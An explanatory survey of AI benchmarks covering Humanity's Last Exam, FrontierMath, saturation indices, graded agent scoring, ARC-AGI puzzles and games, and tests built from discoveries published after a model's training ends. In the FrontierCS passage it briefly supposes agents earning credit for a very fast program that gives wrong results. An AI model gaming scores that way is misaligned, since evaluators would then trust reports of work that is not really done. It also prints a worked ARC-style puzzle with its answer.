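The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI released Humanity's Last Exam in January 2025. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), published in Nature, describes the exam. Nearly 1,000 people contributed questions, most of them professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees, and the best 50 questions earned $5,000 each. Every question had to have one short, definite answer that a quick web search would not turn up. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. Another asks for a translation of the Palmyrene inscription on a Roman tombstone. Mathematics accounts for 41% of the 2,500 public questions, and the makers keep a further set private.

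The makers first tested each question on several leading models and rejected it if the models could answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that the models failed. Specialists then reviewed and revised these in two rounds and chose the final set.

This filter guaranteed low scores at the start, and the makers acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design. GPT-4o got 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 got 8.0%. The models scored above zero because a model can fail a question once and get it right the next time, so the makers warned against treating small gains near zero as progress.

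The filter also lets through questions with a wrong answer in the key, because a model that answers such a question correctly counts as failing it. Suppose people submitted 70,000 questions and 5% of the keys were wrong. Almost all of those 3,500 questions would pass the filter and make up 27% of the 13,000 that passed. The reviewers then had to catch such questions, and they evidently missed some. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong, and the exam's makers partly replicated the finding. In September 2026 they released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions.

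Scores have risen substantially. GPT-5, which came out after the exam, scored 25.3%. By 1 May 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Scale AI's ranking with 46.4%, according to the encyclopaedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam*. In September, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* listed 57.2% for that model and 65.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Those models could use tools, so their scores are hard to compare with the earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 80.2% on HLE-Diamond.

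"Humanity's Last Exam" stated in advance that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed questions and knowledge of current science, but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities". It described the exam as a test of structured academic problems, not of open-ended research or creative problem-solving. The makers hoped the exam would hasten the move to more open-ended tests. Wolf had named it as an example of what AI tests get wrong, and its makers largely agree with him about its limits.

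### FrontierMath and its answer key

Epoch AI, a research institute, built FrontierMath with more than 70 mathematicians, as *Thinking Machines* (2025) recounts. The problems are original, and Epoch has published only twelve of them. Tiers 1–3 range from undergraduate problems to ones suited to an advanced graduate student. In July 2025, Epoch added Tier 4, a set of problems that professors and postdoctoral researchers devised as short research projects.

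According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can reason at length and run programs before submitting a short function that returns its answer, often a whole number. A correct answer earns one point, anything else earns nothing, and nobody grades the reasoning. The problem writers try to choose answers that are hard to guess, but *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that hard questions alone do not make a test of mathematical reasoning, since a model may reach the answer by a shortcut.

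In March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro solved a FrontierMath Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, but it probably took a shortcut. Epoch allows models to look up papers, and GPT-5.4 Pro seems to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. The headline of a news article about this, *GPT 5.4 solves previously unsolved math problem* (2026), is misleading because the problem was unsolved only by models. The problem's author had supplied the answer, which Epoch needed to score the model's reply.

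FrontierMath's answer key turned out to be unreliable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that in May 2026 an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The revised version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed 7. If the recorded answers to all 19 were wrong, a mathematician who made no mistakes would have scored 62% on the original Tier 4.

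The best score on Tiers 1–3 rose from 24.8% in September 2025 to 50% in March 2026. On Tier 4, the best score was about 5% at the launch in July 2025, and Epoch had thought that some of the problems might remain "unsolved by AI for decades". Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems (97.6%) in the revised version of Tier 4.

### What OpenAI could see

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and many of the mathematicians who wrote its problems did not know this. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems and has the solutions to all but 50 of them. Under the contract, Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the funding. Epoch asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only ahead of announcing its o3 model. Even then, Epoch did not at first make clear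 who owned the problems and who could see them.

Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. A commenter on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, advised Epoch to get the agreement in writing. A developer can also benefit from a test without training on it. A commenter on another post, *Some lessons from the OpenAI FrontierMath debacle*, noted that a company that can run the benchmark at will can see which changes to a model raise the score and so improve its models faster.

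The problems that Epoch withheld from OpenAI help check whether access to the others raised scores. By March 2026, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, with their solutions, and Epoch kept the other 20 to itself. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems OpenAI had and 55% of those it did not have. On Tiers 1–3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the Tier 4 difference is the opposite of what a leak would produce.

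Companies without this access have also done well. In a blind test in May 2026, Epoch staff typed the Tier 4 problems into a Google research system so that its developers never saw them. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that the system solved 23 of the 48 problems (48%). Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% on the revised version. OpenAI's access therefore cannot explain the general rise in scores. It could still have added a few points to OpenAI's own scores, because tuning a model to the style of an exam would raise its score on the held-back problems too, much as practice on half of MuSR raised Olmo's accuracy on the other half.

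### When the leading models tie

Hiding the questions protects an exam against leaks, but models may still improve until it can no longer distinguish between them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues studied this in 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026). They call a benchmark saturated if the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level that models seem able to reach on it. If the scores are close together but low, they call the benchmark stagnated, since a better kind of model may spread the scores out again.

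Their index compares the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅, on a test of n questions:

$$S = e^{-R^2}, \qquad R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\sqrt{\dfrac{s_1(1-s_1)}{\sqrt{n}} + \dfrac{s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}}}$$

The denominator estimates how far apart two scores might be by chance. On a test of 2,500 questions where the best model gets 90% and the fifth best gets 88%, S is 0.90. If the fifth best gets 80%, S falls to 0.14. Akhtar and colleagues counted a benchmark as highly saturated if S was at least 0.7, which was true of 29 of the 60 benchmarks.

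The "nearly half" figure depends heavily on one choice in the formula. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions to stop very large tests from dominating the results, so a test of 2,500 questions counts as if it had 50. With the full 2,500, the gap between 90% and 88% would give an S below 0.01, and the same test would look far from saturated. Using the full number for all 60 benchmarks hardly changed their order from most to least saturated, but only 18% of them stayed in the same one of the study's five bands. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are more saturated than about how many are saturated.

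Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks and concluded that secrecy alone does not prevent it. However, only 4 of their 60 benchmarks were private. If half of all benchmarks are saturated, four chosen at random will all be unsaturated one time in sixteen, so even if none of the private ones had been saturated, that would have been weak evidence that privacy helps. FrontierMath provides clearer evidence that private benchmarks can saturate. Epoch kept nearly all of the FrontierMath problems unpublished, and models still went from about 5% to 97.6% on Tier 4, because privacy doesn't stop models from getting better at mathematics.

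Saturation was somewhat more common among older benchmarks, affecting 54.5% of those over five years old and 42.9% of those under two, but this trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age. Larger tests were also less saturated, partly because the formula gives a lower saturation value (S) for a larger test size (n) at any given pair of scores.

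Tier 4 shows that one model can solve nearly all of an exam while others still score much lower. OpenAI's announcement gives scores on the revised version for five models, from 73.2% to 97.6%. The formula gives a low S, about 0.18, because the fifth model is well behind. Tier 4 can still rank the models of September 2026, but a new model could solve only one more problem than the best of them.

### Work that is better than the reference

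A test that compares a model's work with a person's has a different kind of cap. Many newer benchmarks test agents, which are models set up to act on a computer, for example by writing and running programs. Some tasks in these benchmarks have no single right answer. If the task is to speed up a program, the result is a running time, which can always be shorter. Most of these benchmarks still record only whether the agent passed or failed.

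Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored existing results from eight agent benchmarks to find out what pass-or-fail grading loses. One of them, ALE-Bench, consists of 40 programming contests whose problems have no practical perfect solution, so entrants look for the best one they can find. Its official score measures how well an agent did in each contest, and it separates the ten best models into three groups. Dong and colleagues then graded the same runs as pass or fail, with the median human contestant as the pass mark, so a run that narrowly beat that contestant earned the same mark as one that beat nearly everybody. All ten models tied, and five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, even though 47.8% of runs across all 145 models had beaten the median human.

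Giving partial credit for work below the human's level did not separate the tied models. When Dong and colleagues kept the pass mark but gave extra credit for the margin above it, the three groups reappeared. Raising the pass mark to the contest winner's score separated the newer models into two groups, but 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 then scored zero on every contest. A pass mark distinguishes only models whose ability is close to it, so a higher one no longer distinguishes the weaker models.

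The remedy that Dong and colleagues propose is a graded score:

$$s = \frac{\log(J/J_{\text{base}})}{\log(J_{\text{ref}}/J_{\text{base}})}$$

J is the value the agent achieved, J_base is a starting level, and J_ref is the human reference. If an expert made a program run 4 times as fast, an agent that matches this scores 1, one that doubles the original speed scores 0.5, and one that makes the program 16 times as fast scores 2. Scores are limited to between 0 and 3 so that no single task can dominate the average, and an agent whose work fails a validity check gets 0.

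Graded scores can reveal large differences on a single task that pass/fail grading hides. In a rerun of Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, three models tied on passes and failures. All three passed every attempt at a task about optimising a portfolio calculation, but Claude Opus 5 typically made the program 10.9 times as fast and the other two 1.3 times. The test program measures such quantities and then discards them. However, only 18 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks compare a quantity with a threshold in this way, and graded scores don't help on every benchmark. On MLE-bench, where agents enter old machine-learning competitions, pass/fail grading already separated the leaders, and the graded score made them harder to tell apart.

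A higher score does not always mean better work. In *FrontierCS 2* (2026), a benchmark of computer science research and development, a submission must meet a threshold on every measure. Most runs with a higher final score than the human reference missed at least one threshold. An uncapped score therefore needs a strict validity check, or agents can get credit for a very fast program that gives wrong results.

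A valid score above 1 is a new result if the reference is the best solution anyone has found, but not if it is the median contestant's. A pass/fail test would hide a new result of this kind. On Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, an answer can only be right or wrong, so there is no finer score to recover. A model that found the answer by inventing a better method than the question writer's would get one point, the same as a model that found it with the help of an old preprint.

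### What a ranking establishes

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". He considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, and has studied why they drove progress anyway. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes two occasions when a benchmark changed the direction of the whole field. In 1987, the most advanced AI of the day failed to outperform supposedly dumb statistical methods on a US defence agency's speech recognition test, which helped cause a long slump in AI research. In 2012, a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin at classifying images from the ImageNet collection, and the field turned to deep learning.

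Both results compared methods, and a flawed test can still support a comparison. If errors in the answer key lower every method's score by about the same amount, the methods will still rank in the same order. Researchers needed that order to choose a method. Neither ranking showed how well the top-ranked method would understand speech or recognise objects outside the test.

Even the ranking is unreliable when the gaps between scores are smaller than the test's errors. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether agents can fix faults in real software, neighbouring agents near the top are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart. Stricter checks reject 17.7% of the median agent's accepted fixes, and this rate differs between agents by about 2 points. Correcting the errors reversed 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs that were not tied. Dong and colleagues found that deleting the same share of accepted fixes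 at random reversed about as many pairs, so the order of these neighbours was mostly noise.

### Do exam scores predict discoveries?

Exam results can be a good guide to abilities the exam does not test directly. Universities choose doctoral students partly by their marks, although no exam question is a research problem. A model that solves problems that take a specialist days is surely more likely to solve an open problem than a model that struggles with James's letters.

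Of the 1,000 imaginary models, 100 could make discoveries, but a high exam score was hardly any evidence of that ability because most of the other 900 also scored highly. On a harder exam, perhaps 95 of the 100 would score highly but only 90 of the 900. A high score would then raise the probability that a model can make discoveries from 10% to 51%. Whether FrontierMath is such an exam depends on how well its scores have correlated with actual discoveries.

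The table lists the best dated Tier 4 scores alongside AI's first widely noticed results in mathematics. The October score is from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and the dates of the results from May to August are from Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*.

| Month | Best Tier 4 score | Results found with AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | About 5% | – |
| October 2025 | 13% (GPT-5 Pro) | – |
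| January 2026 | 31% (GPT-5.2 Pro) | – |
| March 2026 | 38% (GPT-5.4 Pro) | – |
| May 2026 | 48% (Google's system) | Disproof of the unit distance conjecture, announced by OpenAI |
| July 2026 | – | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found using Claude Fable 5 |
| August 2026 | – | Results on ten problems, announced by OpenAI |
| September 2026 | 97.6% on the revised version (GPT-6 Astra) | Two results on gaps between prime numbers, announced by OpenAI |

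None of these results came while the best Tier 4 score was below 40%, and all of them came within about four months of its reaching 48%. This is the order one would expect if the scores were a good guide to the ability to produce new results. Taking Tier 4 seriously in early 2026, rather than dismissing it as another exam, would have left people better prepared for that summer.

But the date would have been just as good a predictor, since any two things that rise over the same fourteen months will correlate. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) notes that scores on nearly all benchmarks rise together, even in unrelated subjects, so coding scores would have shown much the same pattern. The 48% is also less significant than it seems. Google's system had no limit on computation, unlike the models in Epoch's usual tests, and its answers were graded against a key that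 still contained the errors Epoch fixed a month later. If a flawless solver could have scored at most 62% against that key, the system had already reached more than three quarters of the maximum.

The scores and the results also come largely from different systems, since Google's system had the best score in May but OpenAI announced the disproof. The right-hand column lists only successes. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "successes are announced and failures are not", so nobody outside the companies knows how many problems the models tried. The column's starting point is also a matter of judgement, because AI had also solved some lesser open problems that attracted little notice.

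A fairer test compares models of about the same date on the same open problems. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes one that Epoch ran in September 2026 on 68 unsolved problems. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none, although they had scored between 83% and 88% on Tier 4. GPT-6 Astra had the highest Tier 4 score of the four, which is slight evidence that Tier 4 scores predict success on open problems. But even if the two were unrelated, the only model to solve anything would be the top scorer one time in four. Humanity's Last Exam scores would have predicted the wrong model, because both Claude models scored higher on it than GPT-6 Astra.

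A model that solved 97.6% of the problems with known answers solved 3% of the 68 unsolved problems, so a score near the top reveals little about how far models still have to go. Part of the difference comes from the rules, because the unsolved problems required a complete proof in Lean within a budget of $300, while Tier 4 required only a final answer. Claude Fable 5 solved none of the 68 but had helped to find the Jacobian counterexample in July, so a score of zero did not mean that a model was useless for research.

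Epoch suggests two explanations for why benchmark scores rise together. Models may have some general ability that affects all their scores, as IQ is supposed to affect people's. If so, a hard exam would measure some of what research needs, and its scores should continue to predict discoveries. Or companies may work on many subjects at once, for instance by buying training data for each, in which case a high exam score might reflect only preparation for exams. Eight rows of dates and one comparison of four models are not enough to tell which explanation is right. That would take many more models, released at about the same time, and a record of every attempt they made on the same open problems, including the failures.

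## ARC-AGI: puzzles made so that knowledge does not help

A model trained on most published biology and mathematics starts a specialist exam with a large advantage over a person. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, wanted a test on which that knowledge would not help. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can give a system as much skill as they like through built-in knowledge or unlimited practice material.

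People tend to assume that someone who plays chess well is intelligent, and Chollet thinks this is reasonable. Nobody is born knowing chess, so the player must have learned it using a general ability to learn. A chess program's skill, however, may come entirely from its programmers. We can infer intelligence from skill in people only because we know roughly how people acquire skills.

### Dividing by what a system already knew

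Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it knew beforehand and how much practice it had. His formula, slightly condensed, is

$$I = \underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

T is a task, θ is the skill level that counts as having learned it, and ω is the value we place on learning it. C is a course of practice that brings the system to that level, and p is the probability that the system goes through that course. The other three quantities are fractions of the shortest program that does the task well enough. P (priors) is the fraction the system has before any practice, and E (experience) is the fraction that practice supplies. GD (generalisation difficulty) is the fraction still missing when the system has both its starting knowledge and the shortest program that handles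 the practice examples perfectly.

Suppose the shortest program for a task is 1,000 bits long and two systems learn the task equally well. The first starts with 100 of the bits, gets 300 from practice and works out the other 600, so its fraction is 0.6/(0.1 + 0.3) = 1.5. The second starts with 900, gets 50 from practice and works out the other 50, so its fraction is 0.05/(0.9 + 0.05), or about 0.05. By this measure the first system is nearly thirty times as intelligent as the second, although both would get the same mark in an exam.

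Nobody can calculate these fractions for a real system, because no program can find the length of the shortest program in every case. Chollet offers the formula as a guide for designing tests, not as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of it.

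### One puzzle, from examples to answer

Chollet designed his test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to keep P and E small and about equal for everyone. Its puzzles rely only on expectations that some developmental psychologists think people are born with, such as that objects persist and collide, and on small numbers and simple geometry. They contain no words, arrows or pictures of real things. Each puzzle has about three examples, each with an input grid of coloured cells and the matching output grid. The solver must then produce the exact output for a new input.

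In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch. A smaller version might look like this, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty cells:

```
            Input            Output

Example 1   R . . B .        . . R B .
            . . . . .        . . . . .
            . . . . .        . . . . .

Example 2   . . . . R        . . . . .
            . . . . .        . . . . R
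            . . . . B        . . . . B

Test        . . . . .
            B . . . R            ?
            . . . . .
```

Example 1 fits both "move red two cells to the right" and "move red towards blue until they touch". In example 2, red moves one cell down, so only the second rule fits both examples. Red must therefore move three cells to the left in the test grid, and the middle row becomes B R followed by three empty cells. Neither example contains a move to the left or a move of three cells, so a solver that copied a move from the examples would fail.

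### From 3% to 95.8%

For years, training language models on more text did little to raise their scores on these puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers scaled their models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, while the best score stayed around 34%. In late 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 76% at an estimated $200 per puzzle and 88% at $20,000 per puzzle.

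ARC-AGI-1 was also vulnerable to brute-force search. The entries in a 2020 competition together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, mostly by having a computer try enormous numbers of possible rules. In March 2025 the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles combine several rules. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a frame, resize the coloured shapes and fit them into matching holes. Each puzzle was solved by at least two members of the public, and testers solved about two thirds of the grids they attempted.

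In May 2025, o3 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at its medium setting. Chollet and colleagues treat scores below 5% as noise. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Much smaller systems also improved. In ARC Prize's yearly competition, where entries have to work offline, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

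The puzzles seem to require very little knowledge from books. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program that searches for short rules without using a neural network. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. But they designed it for this test and gave it pattern-matchers for the basic concepts that the puzzles use, so its score partly reflects their preparation.

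### Millions of practice puzzles

Chollet wanted a test that nobody could practise for, but language models have made that much harder to achieve. A developer can have a model invent new puzzles, solve them and check the solutions, then train it on the successful reasoning and repeat the process millions of times. In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation says it believes something like this happened with the first two versions of the test, whether or not the developers intended it.

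The foundation's evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Models receive the grids as digits that stand for colours. The foundation's prompt didn't name the test or explain the digits, but in its reasoning the model referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which are the colours ARC-AGI uses. It had almost certainly seen ARC-AGI material in training, which is unsurprising because Chollet put the public puzzles online in 2019. The colour match doesn't show how much practice the model had or how much that practice raised its score.

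Practice of this kind restores the advantage of experience. It gives a model a larger P and leaves it less to work out, but the score does not show whether a model has had this practice. The advantage does not require contamination, because a model can know many similar puzzles without having seen the hidden ones. GPT-6.2 Astra's 95.8% is therefore strong evidence that it can find and apply a rule it has not seen in exactly that form, but weaker evidence that it learns efficiently in Chollet's sense.

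### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with simple games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can use some combination of five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. A player might press a key, notice that a block moves, discover that another block stops it, and learn what the goal was only when the level ends. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 private, which it deliberately made different from the public ones.

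The score depends on how few actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

where a is the player's number of actions and h is the number taken by a slightly better than average human tester who completed the level. If h is 10, a model that takes 20 actions scores 25% and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, and no game can score above 100%. Squaring the ratio penalises trial and error, which had been the winning approach in a trial competition in 2025.

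At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, the highest of the leading models, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. The foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. OpenAI later estimated that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### What the model may remember

A model plays through a harness, a program that passes it each picture of the game and sends back its moves. The foundation's standard harness gives every model the same short instructions and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes in its replies. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticises the harness for discarding the model's private reasoning after every move, so that the model has to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also drops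 the oldest moves once the record grows too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the model summarise long records, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

ARC Prize now also reports scores with a "provider adapter", which preserves a model's reasoning between moves in much the same way. These are the scores on the private games, with Faisal as the source for the last three rows:

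| Model | Reported | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December 2026 | 81.2% | – |

Comparing scores across the two columns exaggerates the progress. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own launch coverage compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the scores came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The adapter made so much difference that GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with it even when its reasoning effort was set to "none".

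The foundation had good reason to distrust special harnesses. Researchers at Duke University built one while working with a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another. Such a harness can supply strategies that people worked out, whereas the provider adapter gives the model only its own earlier thoughts. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also play badly. The adapter score is therefore the better measure of whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game. The standard score is better for comparing companies, and on it Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

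We cannot tell from either harness how much a model was trained on similar games before the test. The best standard score rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months, and the adapter cannot explain the rise because none of those models used it. Companies may have built models that learn better, trained them on many invented games, or both. The foundation keeps specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it cannot inspect a company's training data.

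GPT-6 Astra's play shows that it adapted to the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules, invented a shorthand to keep track of the game, and needed fewer actions than the median tester on 96% of levels. Practice could have taught it what kinds of rules games have, but it still had to discover which ones applied in a game it had never seen.

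Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, is more open about preparation than the companies. His system uses an openly available model that keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games. However, he had built it for this competition and trained some versions further on records of its earlier runs.

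In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, called GPT-6 Astra's explicit models of the games impressive. He thinks the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects many problems on open-ended real-world tasks.

### New to the model, known to the maker

The test puzzles and games are private, so a model cannot just recall the answers. But the people who made the puzzles and games already know how to solve them, so a model's solution is new to the model but not to the world (in Boden's terms, P-creative but not H-creative).

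A model could still find a way through a level that nobody had thought of. The foundation gives the example of a trick that takes 2 actions where people need 20. The ratio h/a would then be 10, but the formula counts it as 1.15 so that one odd level cannot distort the total. This is sensible for comparing models with people, but it gives almost no extra credit for the closest thing to a discovery that these games allow.

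A low score does not rule out discovery either. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% on the standard harness, had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics. When its reasoning was preserved, the model scored 38.3% on the public games, still below OpenAI's estimate for the average person. Chollet's formula counts prior knowledge against a system, but mathematicians need a great deal of it. A model can apparently use vast knowledge to prove something new and still learn unfamiliar games less efficiently than most people.

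The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will target an "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas.

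## Tests whose answers were published after the training data ends

Test-makers can test a model on real discoveries published after its training cutoff, which it cannot have read about. They tell the model what people knew before the discovery, prevent it from searching the web, and compare its answer with the published one. Wolf suggests such a test in his postscript, using a recent discovery as a modern equivalent of special relativity.

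Suppose a model's training text ends in June and a laboratory publishes a finding in September. If the model reaches the same finding unaided in October, it could have done so in July, when the finding would have been new. But the model may pass because its training text included an early report of the finding, or because the finding was an obvious next step and easy to guess. It may also fail because it gave a different answer that is also true.

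### Questions from last month's biology papers

*Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DBench-Bio, a benchmark with new questions every month. A program collects abstracts from highly ranked journals in 12 fields of biology, selecting them by the date each paper entered PubMed, an index of medical literature. The language model DeepSeek-V3.2 turns each abstract into one question about the main finding and a short list of points as the answer. It then rates each pair, and the program discards any that are unclear, off-topic or about a side issue. The December 2025 edition has 4,231 questions and the January 2026 edition has 3,791.

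DeepSeek-V3.2 also grades the answers, from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (agrees with the published answer on every core fact). Three biologists checked 200 pairs, and Yang and colleagues concluded that the model's judgements could substitute for an expert's.

All the models scored low on DBench-Bio. GPT-5.2 did best, and mathematical and computational biology was the hardest field. Models that reason at length had all scored above 90% on the biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Gemini 3 Flash led on those questions but did comparatively badly on DBench-Bio. Searching the older literature didn't help much by itself. Yang and colleagues conclude that models are good at retrieving knowledge but poor at deriving it.

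The failures that Yang and colleagues give as examples may have another explanation. One question is how brusatol, a plant compound, inhibits stomach cancer. According to the published answer, it makes cells break down an enzyme called P4HA2, which lowers their lactate and, several steps later, slows cell division. The model's answer was that brusatol suppresses a protective pathway called NRF2, among other effects. The researchers had found the role of P4HA2 by experiment, and probably no one could have picked it out of the thousands of proteins in a cell by reasoning from earlier papers. The model's answer may also be true, since a drug can act in several ways, but Yang and colleagues count it as an error.

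This kind of grading can give a low score to a model that reasons well. Suppose a drug works by four mechanisms and a new paper reports one of them. A model that correctly works out one of the four, each with equal probability, will match the paper a quarter of the time. Yang and colleagues give no scores for biologists, who would also have had to guess at P4HA2.

Other questions hardly involve a discovery. One is how cancer cells escape the immune system, and the answer key lists four ways. The model's answer included two of them and others that were not in the key. One of the four is displaying a protein called PD-L1, which holds back immune cells. Doctors have used drugs that block PD-L1 since 2016.

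The questions can also reveal part of the finding. For example, asking how brusatol inhibits stomach cancer shows that it does. Wolf wanted to see whether a model would start asking the right questions, but DBench-Bio supplies the questions, so it leaves out the hardest part of his test.

### Picking out the papers behind an idea

*ResearchBench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model can recognise what led to a hypothesis. Liu and colleagues assume that most hypotheses combine a research question with a few pieces of earlier knowledge. For example, backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, combined the chain rule from calculus with the problem of how to train multi-layer networks. They used a language model to break down 1,386 papers from 2024, in 12 disciplines, into these parts. Doctoral students checked the breakdowns of 62 papers and found major mistakes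 in about 8%.

In one task, the model receives a research question and the titles and abstracts of 75 earlier papers. Two or three of these inspired the researchers' hypothesis. The others are decoys, some closely related to the question, some from the same discipline and some from unrelated ones. The model picks the three most promising papers from each of five groups of 15, and then the best three of the 15 that remain. GPT-4o kept 83.4% of the true inspirations after the first round and 45.7% after the second. Random choice would have kept 20% and 4%.

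These results are good evidence that even a model from 2024 could recognise useful connections between pieces of research, which recombination requires, but weaker evidence that it could have found those connections itself. A scientist has to find the inspiring paper among millions, whereas here it was already on a list of 75. The research question also came from a model that had read the finished paper, so its wording may contain hints. GPT-4o's final score ranged from 35.4% in physics to 75.3% in energy science, perhaps because inspirations in some fields are much more closely related to the question.

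### Proposals without an answer key

In *AGENTIDEABENCH* (Mo, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a model proposes one testable hypothesis, in 80 to 150 words, in a narrow field of research. It either reads a list of papers that the team chose or searches the literature itself, with up to ten requests. Three other models then mark the proposal without a correct answer to compare it with. They give it 1 to 10 on each of five qualities, of which originality counts most. They receive up to eight related papers and must justify the originality mark by comparing the proposal with them.

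Searching raised the proposals' feasibility by 1.21 points on average but did not make them more original. Models with neither a list nor search did about as well as those with the list.

Newer models scored higher, and Mo and colleagues wanted to rule out the possibility that these models had memorised the recent papers behind the tasks. They made three checks:

- They confirmed that the papers had come out after the training cutoff of nearly every model.
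- They looked at whether a model did better on papers closer to its cutoff, and found that its marks hardly changed with the distance.
- They asked 21 models to recite each paper's background and reference list. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the recited backgrounds scored 0.014, and in 91% of cases the model replied that it did not know the paper. Models that could reproduce more of a target paper scored slightly lower on their proposals, with a correlation of −0.32.

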